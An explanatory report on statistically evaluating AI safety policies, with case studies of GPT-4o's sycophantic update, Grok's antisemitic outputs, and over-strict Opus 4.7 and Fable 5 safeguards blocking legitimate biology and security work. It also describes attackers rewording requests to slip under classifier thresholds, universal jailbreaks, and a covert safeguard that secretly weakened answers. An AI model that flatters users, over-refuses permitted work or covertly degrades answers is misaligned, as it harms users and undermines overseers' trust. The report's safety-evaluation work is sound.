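Before looking at any results, the company should check that the groups have the expected sizes. Twitter's two groups had 109,551 and 109,501 people, each 25 away from half the total. In an even random split of that many users, each group would typically be about 234 away from half. If a test of 100,000 people split into 50,700 and 49,300, the deviation would be more than four times what chance typically produces, and the most likely explanation would be a fault, such as software that fails to record some people whom the candidate blocks.

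The check has to count users rather than the messages they send. Twitter's control group wrote 226,095 replies that qualified for the prompt, and the treatment group wrote 212,848. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the prompt caused it by changing how people behaved.

### Users who influence one another

A live test gives the candidate policy to half the users and compares them with the other half. The company wants to know how outcomes would differ between everyone having the policy and no one having it. The two comparisons give the same result only if one user's policy doesn't affect other users.

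On Twitter, the prompt's effect spread to other users, because milder replies drew milder answers. If some of those users were in the control group, they became less offensive too, which would make the prompt look less effective than it was.

On Reddit the bias probably went the other way. Posts written with Post Guidance received 28.6% more comments, but they competed for attention with the control group's posts in the same communities. Suppose readers write 100 comments a day, 56 on posts from the group with the feature and 44 on the control group's. The first group is 27% ahead, but giving everyone the feature might still leave the total at 100. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the gain could shrink for this reason. Assigning whole communities to one group or the other would have avoided the problem, but with only 33 communities the test would have been much less precise.

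Chatbot users influence one another mainly by sharing prompts. A wording that gets past the candidate policy can spread to people under the current policy, and so can one that helps doctors avoid wrongful blocks. Assigning whole organisations to one policy or the other keeps some of this sharing within one group, but prompts posted on public forums can reach both groups.

The two policies in a test can affect each other through shared training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes this problem in recommendation systems, where one group's clicks help train the algorithm that serves the other group. If a company retrained its current classifier on conversations from both groups during a test, the classifier would learn from cases that only the candidate policy had allowed. The company should keep both policies unchanged until the test ends, or train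 each only on data from its own group.

People who set out to misuse a system may look for the group with the looser policy. Suppose each group would normally send 1,000 harmful requests, of which the current policy misses 10% and the candidate 12%. If the people who send 200 of the current group's requests move to the candidate's group, the current policy misses 80 of 800 and the candidate misses 144 of 1,200. The candidate then appears to miss 80% more harmful requests than the current policy, when the true increase is 20%. If the candidate is the stricter policy, people move out of its group instead, which makes it look better than it is.

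The company can look for this by comparing the number of harmful requests, blocked or not, in the two groups. It can also keep each account in the same group throughout the test and treat linked accounts as one person. It can apply the current policy to any account opened after the test began and exclude that account from the analysis.

### Reactions that change, and users who leave

The effect of a warning can wear off. People cancelled 11% of their replies the first time they saw Twitter's prompt, but a smaller share each time after that. Among people who saw the prompt the same number of times, the share of replies sent unchanged rose from one prompt to the next, so a changing mix of users doesn't explain the decline. Since 63% of those in the test wrote only one qualifying reply, most of the treatment group saw the prompt only once, when it was new to them.

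Over time, legitimate users can learn to explain why they are asking, which reduces wrongful blocks, and attackers can learn which wording works, which increases missed harm. The first week of a test could therefore make a looser policy look safer than it will be in the third month. The company should report results by the time since each person first made a request that the two policies handle differently. It can also keep a small random group on the old policy after promoting the new one, provided the old one isn't more dangerous. For one of its Reference Check tests, the Wikimedia Foundation planned to measure whether newcomers returned later and made another edit with a reference.

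A test can also mislead when one policy drives more people away. Suppose each group contains 100 biologists and 10,000 other users, each of whom would normally send 20 requests. A strict policy wrongly blocks half of the biologists' requests and none of the others'. If everyone stays, it blocks 1,000 of 202,000 requests, or 0.5%. If each biologist leaves after the first block, it blocks about 100 of 200,200, or 0.05%. The measured rate is ten times lower because the policy has driven away the people it harms. Measuring the share of users assigned to each group who are wrongly blocked at least once avoids this problem, since that happens to nearly all the biologists in both cases.

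The same problem arises if researchers look only at people who stayed. Across everyone in the Reddit test, Post Guidance had no significant effect on the number of days people were active (−1.4%). Among people who submitted a post, those with Post Guidance were active on 14% more days. But the feature had discouraged some people from submitting, so the two groups of submitters were no longer alike. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between submitters may be biased. The main analysis should keep everyone in their randomly assigned group, including those who left.

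### Metrics that favour the looser policy

Internet companies usually judge A/B tests by how much people use the product. For a safety policy, that measure favours whichever version refuses less, since users may be very satisfied with a harmful answer. It also penalises reminders to take a break, which are meant to shorten some sessions. A change can do well on such metrics and still have a serious fault, as a GPT-4o update did in 2025.

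More activity doesn't always mean users are satisfied either. The GPT-3.5 users' empty messages were retries of refused requests. To measure the burden on legitimate users, the company should first have graders use the same procedure in both groups to decide which requests were legitimate. It should then compare how many of the users who made those requests got what they needed and came back. Overall use can be a warning sign, but it shouldn't count as a reason to promote a looser policy.

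### Stop rules and limits on exposure

The company should decide before the test what results would end it. For its Tone Check (first called Peacock Check), the Wikimedia Foundation planned to pause the expansion if people completed at least 20% fewer edits when the check appeared. This limit guards against a very large loss of contributions, but a 15% loss would not trigger it. The foundation also planned to track whether people who saw the check were blocked from editing more often, and how often they dismissed it as irrelevant.

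A safety policy needs separate rules for the different outcomes:

- One confirmed case of the gravest kind of harm ends the test, whatever the statistics show.
- An always-valid test, such as the betting score described earlier, monitors less serious missed harm and can end the test at any time.
- A large rise in wrongful blocks or in departures pauses it.
- Good results never end it early.

The company also needs to limit how many people the candidate can affect. In the million-request example, the candidate misses 20 more harmful requests per million. In a test with 7,800 requests per arm, enough to detect the fall in wrongful blocks, it would miss about 0.16 extra harmful requests on average. Detecting the rise in missed harmful requests would take 4.3 million requests per arm, and the company would have to let through about 86 extra harmful requests on average to measure it.

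Giving the candidate a smaller share of traffic reduces exposure to it. If it gets 1%, the large control group adds almost no uncertainty, and about 2,000 requests under the candidate are enough to detect the fall in wrongful blocks. The test needs about 200,000 requests in total, which a large company would receive quickly. Detecting the rise in missed harm would still take about 2.4 million requests under the candidate and cause about 47 extra missed harms. Running both policies on the same requests is a better way to estimate missed harm, and the live test is better used to measure users' reactions.

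Limits can also apply to time, individuals and topics. *BAFF* (2026), an experiment on advertising auctions, gave each of five versions 20% of traffic regardless of performance, and ran the comparison for only three days to limit business risk. Twitter showed each user at most two prompts a day. A chatbot company can keep its rules on weapons the same in both groups and test a looser policy only on topics where a mistake would do little harm.

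Many companies start the candidate policy on a tiny share of traffic and increase it in stages, which complicates the analysis. Suppose the candidate gets 1% of traffic in the first week and 50% in the second, when harmful requests double for everyone. Nearly all of the candidate's data come from the second week. If the company pools the two weeks, the candidate appears to miss 48% more harm per request, even if the two policies are identical. The company should compare the groups within each week and then combine the weekly differences.

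## Comparisons without random assignment

A company may have good reasons not to assign safeguards at random, or it may already have applied a new policy to everyone. It can still estimate the policy's effect if it finds a comparison group nearly as good as a random one. Classifier thresholds provide such a group, because the system blocks requests that score just above the threshold and answers very similar ones that score just below it.

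### Just above and just below

Regression discontinuity compares the cases on either side of a threshold. Suppose a classifier blocks requests that score 0.80 or more. A request that scores 0.801 is much like one that scores 0.799, so if their senders behave differently afterwards, the block is the likely reason. If the threshold alone decides who gets blocked, the design is called sharp, and the effect of a block is the jump in the outcome at the threshold:

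effect = Y⁺ − Y⁻

Here Y⁺ is the average outcome as scores approach the threshold from above, and Y⁻ is the average as they approach it from below. If 66% of users just above the threshold return the next week, compared with 70% of those just below it, a block reduces returns by 4 percentage points.

On a chatbot, the design will usually be fuzzy. The main model refuses some requests that score below the threshold, and verified users may get answers above it, so crossing the threshold only makes a refusal more likely. The formula then divides by the increase in the share of requests refused, X:

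effect = (Y⁺ − Y⁻) / (X⁺ − X⁻)

If the share refused jumps from 10% to 90% at the threshold, the effect of a refusal is −4 / 0.8, or −5 points. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) explains that an estimate like this applies only to cases at the threshold whose treatment depends on which side they fall on. It doesn't cover requests that the model would have refused on either side.

Few requests score almost exactly 0.80, so analysts fit a line to the outcomes on each side of that threshold and measure the gap between the lines there. They usually weight a request with score S by 1 − |S − t| / h, where t is the threshold and h, the bandwidth, is the distance from the threshold beyond which they ignore requests. A wider bandwidth provides more data but includes requests that are less alike.

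The comparison fails if people can place their requests just below the threshold. Some influence over the score does not invalidate it, as Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026) note in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, but precise control does. An attacker who rewords a blocked request in small steps until it gets through has nearly that much control. The company should therefore use only each user's first request near the threshold, and check whether scores pile up just below it.

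Kireyev's comparison of near-identical prompts could not give a precise estimate for Llama-2-13b-chat because the model, which refused 68% of risky prompts, refused too predictably. Regression discontinuity, by contrast, works when a fixed threshold determines the decision.

### Two thresholds on Facebook

The largest published example comes from Facebook. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million public comments that US adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. If it passed a higher one, Facebook deleted the comment, warned the author, and suspended repeat offenders for a day.

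The researchers say randomised experiments are difficult here because exempting some users from moderation would leave up content that might harm others, and malicious users could exploit the exemption to post such content. They instead used the first comment in each thread, or by each user, that scored within 0.05 of a threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. The design was fuzzy because user reports and other systems also affected what Facebook removed.

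They measured later rule-breaking by the number of further comments that Facebook hid or deleted:

| Action and group | Change in later rule-breaking | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, threads of 20 or fewer comments | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| Same threads, without the original author | −0.88 | −1.53 to −0.22 |
| Deletion, longer threads | +2.27 | −3.02 to +7.56 |
| Deletion, first-time offenders, 7 days | −0.117 | −0.151 to −0.084 |
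| Deletion, first-time offenders, 28 days | −0.192 | −0.291 to −0.092 |
| Deletion, repeat offenders, 28 days | −0.277 | −0.483 to −0.072 |
| Hiding, threads of 20 or fewer comments | +0.023 | −0.096 to +0.142 |
| Hiding, first-time offenders, 7 days | +0.007 | −0.011 to +0.026 |

Just below the deletion threshold, short threads had an average of 1.5 later comments hidden or deleted, and first-time offenders had an average of 0.23 in the following week. Deletion therefore cut rule-breaking by about half or more in both groups. The result for longer threads is too imprecise to show whether deletion had any effect.

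First-time offenders also wrote about 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, compared with an average of 13 just below the threshold. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that this drop faded while the drop in rule-breaking lasted. The evidence that rule-breaking stayed lower is good, but the 28-day interval for comments, from 10.1 fewer to 6.1 more, is too wide to show that commenting recovered.

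The effect of hiding was not significant, but for first-time offenders the interval rules out a weekly reduction of more than 0.011, about a tenth of the estimated effect of deletion. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result from two later randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, with 100,000 users each. Making offensive content less visible did not significantly change how much of it people wrote.

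According to the appendix to the Facebook study, scores did not pile up on either side of a threshold, and modest changes to the bandwidth made little difference. The researchers also found no significant jumps in behaviour before the comment, which its deletion could not have affected. But automated moderation helped measure the result, as it did with Twitter's prompt, so disguised threats could account for part of the drop. The study also compares deletion with hiding, because Facebook was already hiding comments just below the deletion threshold. Deletion may have a larger effect when compared with no action.

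### Moving the threshold a little or a lot

A regression discontinuity estimate applies to cases near the threshold, so it is most useful for predicting the effect of a small change to the threshold. Suppose the company raises its threshold from 0.80 to 0.82, and 2,000 users a week send a request that scores between the two. Given the 4-percentage-point jump in the earlier example, about 80 more of them should return the next week. Reviewers can also read the system's answers to requests that scored just below 0.80 to judge what the newly allowed answers would contain.

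If the threshold rises to 0.95, the newly allowed requests will include many that are more alarming, from people who may react differently. Sun (2023), in *Extrapolating Away from the Cutoff in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, recommends stating how fast outcomes could plausibly change with the score and reporting the resulting range of effects. If the effect of a refusal is −5 points at 0.80 and changes by at most half a point for every 0.01 of score, it lies between −6 and −4 at 0.82. At 0.95, it lies between −12.5 and +2.5, so its direction is unknown.

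A company that uses different thresholds in different products has more evidence. If one product blocks at 0.80 and another at 0.90, the second shows what happens when the system answers requests that score between the two. Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2018) develop this approach in *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*. It requires assuming that the difference in average outcomes between the two products' users would be the same at every score if both groups had the same treatment.

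People may also respond to the threshold itself. Imai and colleagues analyse an experiment in Malawi that offered pupils about $10 for scoring in the top 15% on an exam. Comparing pupils just above and just below the cutoff suggested that receiving the money improved their later test scores. But the offer itself lowered scores for pupils at the cutoff by more than twice as much, perhaps because the target discouraged them, so the overall effect was negative. The comparison missed this because pupils on both sides had received the same offer. If a strict chatbot threshold leads biologists to stop asking questions, or attackers to change their wording, comparing users on either side of it won't reveal that effect either.

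Regression discontinuity also helps little when a classifier is retrained, because the new classifier scores requests differently and the ones it newly allows may have scored far above the old threshold.

### Staged rollouts

In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) describe Uber's system for staged rollouts. In their example, a new feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, with one day at each stage. Until the last day, a random control group of equal size keeps the old version. Keeping the groups equal prevents the distortion that comes from pooling data from periods when different shares of users had the feature.

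The system continuously compares measures such as app crashes and successful logins between the two groups. If it finds a significant difference, it alerts the developers, and either they or the system can withdraw the feature. Otherwise the rollout continues.

That schedule would be too fast for a safety policy. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, the policies have the error rates from the million-request example, and reviewers find every error:

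| End of day | Share on each policy that day | Wrongful blocks so far, current / candidate | Missed harms so far, current / candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30 / 10 | 1 / 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 180 / 60 | 6 / 7 |
| 3 | 20% | 780 / 260 | 26 / 31 |
| 4 | 50% | 2,280 / 760 | 76 / 91 |

The fall in wrongful blocks is clear on the first day. By the end of the fourth day, the company has only about a 22% chance of detecting the rise in missed harm, and on the fifth day everyone gets the candidate. Zhao and colleagues also offer a schedule based on statistical power, which suits a safety policy better.

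In *SQR*, which describes LinkedIn's approach, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) advise using small early stages only to catch serious problems, then moving quickly to a 50% split for at least a week to measure the effect. In their example, a change cuts revenue by 1%. Testing it for two days at 50% would detect the loss, which two weeks at 10% would miss, and would lose less revenue in total.

This advice applies less well to grave harms, since withdrawing a policy doesn't undo the dangerous answers it has already allowed. As in other randomised live tests, a company with plenty of traffic can limit the damage by keeping the new policy on a small share of that traffic for longer.

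Some failures also take time to appear. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) gives the example of software that gradually uses up a device's memory, crashing some devices within minutes and others after hours. Attackers may need weeks to find a weakness in a new safety policy. Traffic can also shift during the rollout, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that the shift may already have damaged the new version. For example, a classifier retrained during a wave of attacks could fit those attacks too closely.

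### Before and after

Without a control group, a company can only compare results before and after a change. The estimate then includes the effects of everything else that changed. Users ask more chemistry questions during exams and more questions about viruses when an outbreak is in the news, and a new model may refuse more or less often regardless of the policy change. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates also drift under a single model. In Kireyev's data, the refusal rate tripled within one collection period, even though the analysis separated model versions. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards so often in the summer of 2026 that a two-month comparison would mix several changes.

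The people in the data can also change. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) studied Community Notes, which lets users of X (formerly Twitter) add context to misleading posts. After the notes became visible worldwide, fact-checked posts got fewer likes and retweets. The drop disappeared when the researchers looked only at users whose posts had been fact-checked both before and after the expansion, which suggests that contributors had started checking different people. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares app-store ratings across versions of the chatbot app Character AI but doesn't follow individual users, so a fall in ratings could mean that different people wrote reviews.

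Following the same people before and after a change doesn't remove the effects of other events. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined a Twitter rule that tied people's right to write notes to how often they agreed with the eventual consensus. Among 1,202 raters active before and after 1 October 2022, the correlation between their ratings and their estimated ideological match with a note fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers attribute such changes to pressure to conform. But notes became visible to all US users on 6 October, and Elon Musk bought Twitter later that month, so the rule may not explain the whole drop.

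### Holding back a comparison group

A staged rollout becomes an experiment if the company randomly chooses who gets the candidate policy first and compares those users with the rest over the same days. An outbreak or a new model then affects both groups similarly. If the company starts with employees, volunteers or one small country, the early users may differ from everyone else, so the same event may affect the two groups differently.

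The company can also randomise the start date. *Model-assisted inference for dynamic causal effects in staggered rollout cluster randomized experiments* (2025) describes designs in which whole groups, such as organisations, start at randomly chosen times. With 40 organisations, the company could switch ten each month and compare those that had switched with those still waiting. This suits a policy that everyone will eventually receive, but the last month has no comparison group unless some organisations never switch. LinkedIn sometimes keeps about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month after a launch to see whether the effect lasts.

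If the company can't hold back a random group, it has to find another comparison group.

### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a group that kept the old policy from the change in the group that got the new one:

effect = (after − before, new policy) − (after − before, old policy)

Suppose a company changes the policy in its consumer app but not in its business product. Wrongful blocks fall from 3,000 to 1,600 per million requests in the app and from 2,000 to 1,600 in the business product. In a before-and-after comparison of the app, the new policy's estimated effect would be the whole fall of 1,400. Difference-in-differences subtracts the business product's fall of 400, which happened without the new policy, leaving an estimate of 1,000.

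This assumes that, without the change, wrongful blocks would have fallen by the same number in both products. If they would have fallen by the same percentage, the app would have gone from 3,000 to 2,400, and the new policy would have removed only 800. The company can check which pattern fits the earlier months better. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, notes that similar trends before a change make the assumption more plausible but can't prove it. It also warns that the standard regression can give biased results when groups start at different times and the effect changes over time. One reason is that the regression compares later starters with early starters that are still changing.

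Chuai and colleagues used both main designs from this section. They used difference-in-differences to test whether launching Community Notes reduced engagement with misleading posts, and regression discontinuity to test whether displaying a note did. They found no significant reduction in either case, perhaps because notes usually appeared after a post had spread.

As in a randomised live test, people who move between the groups can distort the result. If a stricter policy in the app drives 50 harmful requests to the business product, the app's count falls by 50 and the business product's rises by 50. Difference-in-differences then gives an estimated reduction of 100, although the total hasn't changed.

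Activity can also move to another company's service. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a law against deepfake pornography, and a week later the site MrDeepfakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other sites after these events. They used a synthetic control, which combines several unaffected groups to match the affected group's past. The unaffected groups were forums for other kinds of pornography on the same site. Deepfake activity rose above the predicted level on all three sites. The two events were too close together to separate their effects, and on one site the rise began before either of them, so they can't explain all of it. The rise would not have appeared in MrDeepfakes' own records, where deepfake posts would have fallen to zero.

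## What past releases show

Companies rarely publish a full comparison of two safety policies, but some have explained what went wrong after a release. One of the most detailed accounts is about an update to a model, not to the safeguards around it. The company approved the update based on offline tests, expert review and an A/B test, which are also the usual evidence for a safety policy.

### An update that users liked

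On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

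OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check before a release:

- Offline evaluations cover skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality. For this update they generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations focus mostly on direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- Experts talk to the model at length. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem.
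- A small A/B test compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage. The people who tried this version seemed to like it.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. It therefore had to weigh favorable metrics against a few testers' unease, and it decided based on the metrics.

User approval couldn't reveal this harm because the model did harm by telling people what they wanted to hear. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals in training. The A/B test then used the same kind of rating to judge the result, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. OpenAI believes the new signal weakened the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that several changes in the update had looked beneficial individually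 but may have caused the problem together.

People also rate an answer before they have acted on it. If someone plans to quit a job in anger and gives a thumbs-up to an answer that praises the plan, that rating counts as a success however the plan turns out. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the random assignment was sound but OpenAI measured the wrong outcome. Suppose the flattering version raises the share of positive ratings from 80% to 82%. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 6,000 ratings per arm are enough to detect the rise, and more ratings would only increase confidence that users rate the new version higher. Graders could have looked for sycophancy in a sample of answers from both groups.

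After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some versions early
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

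OpenAI's new rule, which lets testers' doubts block a launch, would have changed the decision in April. But OpenAI didn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how many good updates the rule might block. The early volunteers may not help much with sycophancy unless OpenAI asks them about more than whether they liked the answers.

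### Changes to the system prompt

A company can change a system prompt in minutes, and the new text can affect every conversation at once. On 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, and accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt. Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

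In its full statement, xAI (2025) said it usually evaluates the underlying model first, then connects it to Grok's system prompt and tools and tests the whole system against the kinds of people who use X. It didn't say whether this update went through those tests. Since nobody intended to add the instructions, xAI had probably tested a different prompt from the one Grok received. A company can guard against this by recording the complete text the model receives in production and blocking any release where that text differs from the tested version.

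A similar failure had occurred two months earlier, when Grok made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in answers on various subjects. xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review to modify Grok. Even good tests can't prevent such failures if a change can reach users without passing them.

To find the cause of the July failure, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see what changed. It blamed three lines. The first told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, the second to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Matching a post's tone is harmless when the post is friendly, but produces more extremism when the post is extremist. A test set of ordinary questions could easily miss this, whereas a replay of real threads from X would include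 some hostile ones. xAI simulated the threads that had caused trouble, but only after the failure.

xAI published no rates from its ablations, so outsiders can't judge how much each line contributed. It had also recently changed the prompt on purpose. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that new instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. With two changes so close together, a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't separate their effects.

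Careful testing can also miss a bad instruction. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to make its coding tool, Claude Code, write less by adding an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no decline on the evaluations it had chosen, and it released the change on 16 April. After users complained about the tool, Anthropic ran ablations with a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

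The instruction harmed coding quality, not safety, but a new line about refusals could have similar side effects. The harm came from the instruction in combination with other prompt changes, which makes such problems harder to find. The Grok update added 11 instructions. Removing each one separately takes 11 test runs, and removing every pair takes another 55.

Two other changes to Claude Code had caused problems since March. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and two unrelated experiments made one of the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that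 might make the model less capable.

### Opus 4.7 as a trial for stronger models

In April 2026, Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public and would test new cybersecurity safeguards on less capable models first. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, was the first of these models. Its safeguards automatically blocked requests that suggested prohibited or high-risk uses. Anthropic said what it learned from the safeguards' real-world use would help it work towards a broad release of models as capable as Mythos.

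Trying new safeguards on a model that is weaker at hacking limits the damage when they miss something. Anthropic had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. Legitimate programmers would still run into the safeguards in their daily work, so the release could reveal many wrongful blocks. It could reveal less about missed harm, because skilled attackers have less reason to work on a weaker model. Safeguards that hold on Opus 4.7 may fail on a model that attackers try harder to exploit. Anthropic's announcement mentioned no comparison group, and the model and its safeguards changed together, so a drop in use could have come from either.

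Users soon complained that Opus 4.7's safeguards blocked legitimate work. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which draws on reporting by The Register, counted more than 30 reports of wrongful blocks posted on Claude Code's GitHub page in April. People said the system had refused prompts in Russian, material for a cybersecurity course and work in structural biology. Some had approval for cybersecurity work, but the system didn't recognise it when they used the API. In a forum thread titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply on behalf of the coding tool Cursor described the filters as noticeably stricter than Opus 4.6's, with many false positives on code.

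These reports show that the safeguards blocked some legitimate work, but not how often. Thirty reports could mean 3,000 wrongly blocked users if one in 100 files a report, or 300,000 if one in 10,000 does. Complaints had also been rising since October 2025, six months before Opus 4.7, so the new safeguards can't explain all of them. The unrecognised approvals are still useful evidence without a rate, because they point to a specific fault that engineers can look for and fix.

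### Fable 5's first two months

Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The company published something about both kinds of error at most stages, but the figures don't match up:

| Date in 2026 | Change | What Anthropic published about wrongful blocks | What it published about missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with a wide safety margin | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, rightful or not | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty |
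| 11 June | Hidden safeguard becomes visible | A warning that false positives might rise | No figure |
| 1 July | Return with a new cybersecurity classifier | More flags on routine coding, without a number | Over 99% of attempts with one reported technique blocked |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | Biology fallbacks down by about 85% | The classifier would still "generally trigger" |

The launch figures on missed harm came from people trying to break the safeguards. The bug bounty paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. They found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic reports that an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that the model complied with none. This is good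 evidence that known techniques had stopped working, but it doesn't show how much harm would get through in ordinary traffic.

Anthropic accepted more wrongful blocks to launch Fable 5 sooner. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, says that Anthropic put the classifiers' robustness and coverage first and would improve their precision later. Narrowing the biology classifier before launch would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. As a result, biologists got little benefit from the new model at first, while people in other fields could use it right away.

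The average of under 5% is a poor guide to any particular group. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, when the company Artificial Analysis ran it. Fable 5 still scored 53%, a record at the time. It ranked at or near the top on tests where Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but significantly lower where testers counted refusals as failures.

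The effect of a block also depended on how people reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered blocked requests. The API returned a refusal with a reason by default, and developers had to turn on the fallback or write their own. The same classifier decision could therefore give an app user a slightly weaker answer but stop an API developer's software from working.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

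Anthropic at first hid from users a safeguard against requests for help with building frontier AI models. It targeted work such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which said the safeguard would make the model less effective, for example by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity, rather than switch to a different model.

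Researchers found this passage in the 319-page document within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics argued a tool should either do what a person asks or tell them it won't. By 11 June, Anthropic had revised the system card and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could aim at a narrower target, which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives. This tradeoff is plausible because someone who sees every block can reword the request until it gets through, so the company has to cover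 many variations and will catch more harmless requests.

But hiding a safeguard also hides its mistakes. A student who gets a deliberately weakened answer will probably blame the model or the question, and has no reason to appeal. Retries and complaints, already weak signals of wrongful blocks, become almost useless. The fallback rate would not have included the weakened answers, because they weren't fallbacks. Anthropic could have measured the false positives by reviewing a sample of flagged requests, but nobody outside the company could have checked.

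OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in February 2026, when it started rerouting some requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user reported that the model had become slower and felt different, and that detailed logs showed GPT-5.2 was answering. According to OpenAI's documentation at the time, only a test version of its command-line tool showed a notice of rerouting, and the other versions would follow within days. Most people don't read logs, so a company that measured wrongful rerouting by counting complaints during those days would have missed most of it.

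### Stricter on code, looser on biology

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic added the classifier in response to a single bypass. The 99% figure is recall on that technique and doesn't show how the classifier handles variations, which attackers are likely to try next. Anthropic says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extremely strong, but the company's announcement included no numbers from those tests.

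Anthropic thought the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked as part of their safety margin. On that view, the new classifier prevented little harm, while it flagged more harmless coding requests. A comparison of error counts might well have favoured the old policy. But export controls had taken Fable 5 offline for everyone, so keeping the old classifier may not have been realistic.

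Anthropic then began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easy it is to find

Such scores could help a company set the severity weights in a total-cost formula, and might keep a minor bypass from leading to a broad new block. Anthropic has since been more permissive with Opus 5, a less capable model. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Opus 5 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs.

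The August update, by contrast, let people get help from Fable 5 with interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology, and gave health professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The fall of about 85% therefore mostly benefited people with everyday, educational or clinical questions.

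Anthropic reported an 85% reduction in fallbacks across its products but published no corresponding figure for missed harmful requests. The old classifier blocked almost every biology question, so it can't have missed many harmful ones, and a narrower classifier will probably miss more. If 10,000 weekly fallbacks included 50 harmful requests, the update would remove 8,500 fallbacks, and the published figure would be 85% whether those included none of the harmful requests or 25 of them.

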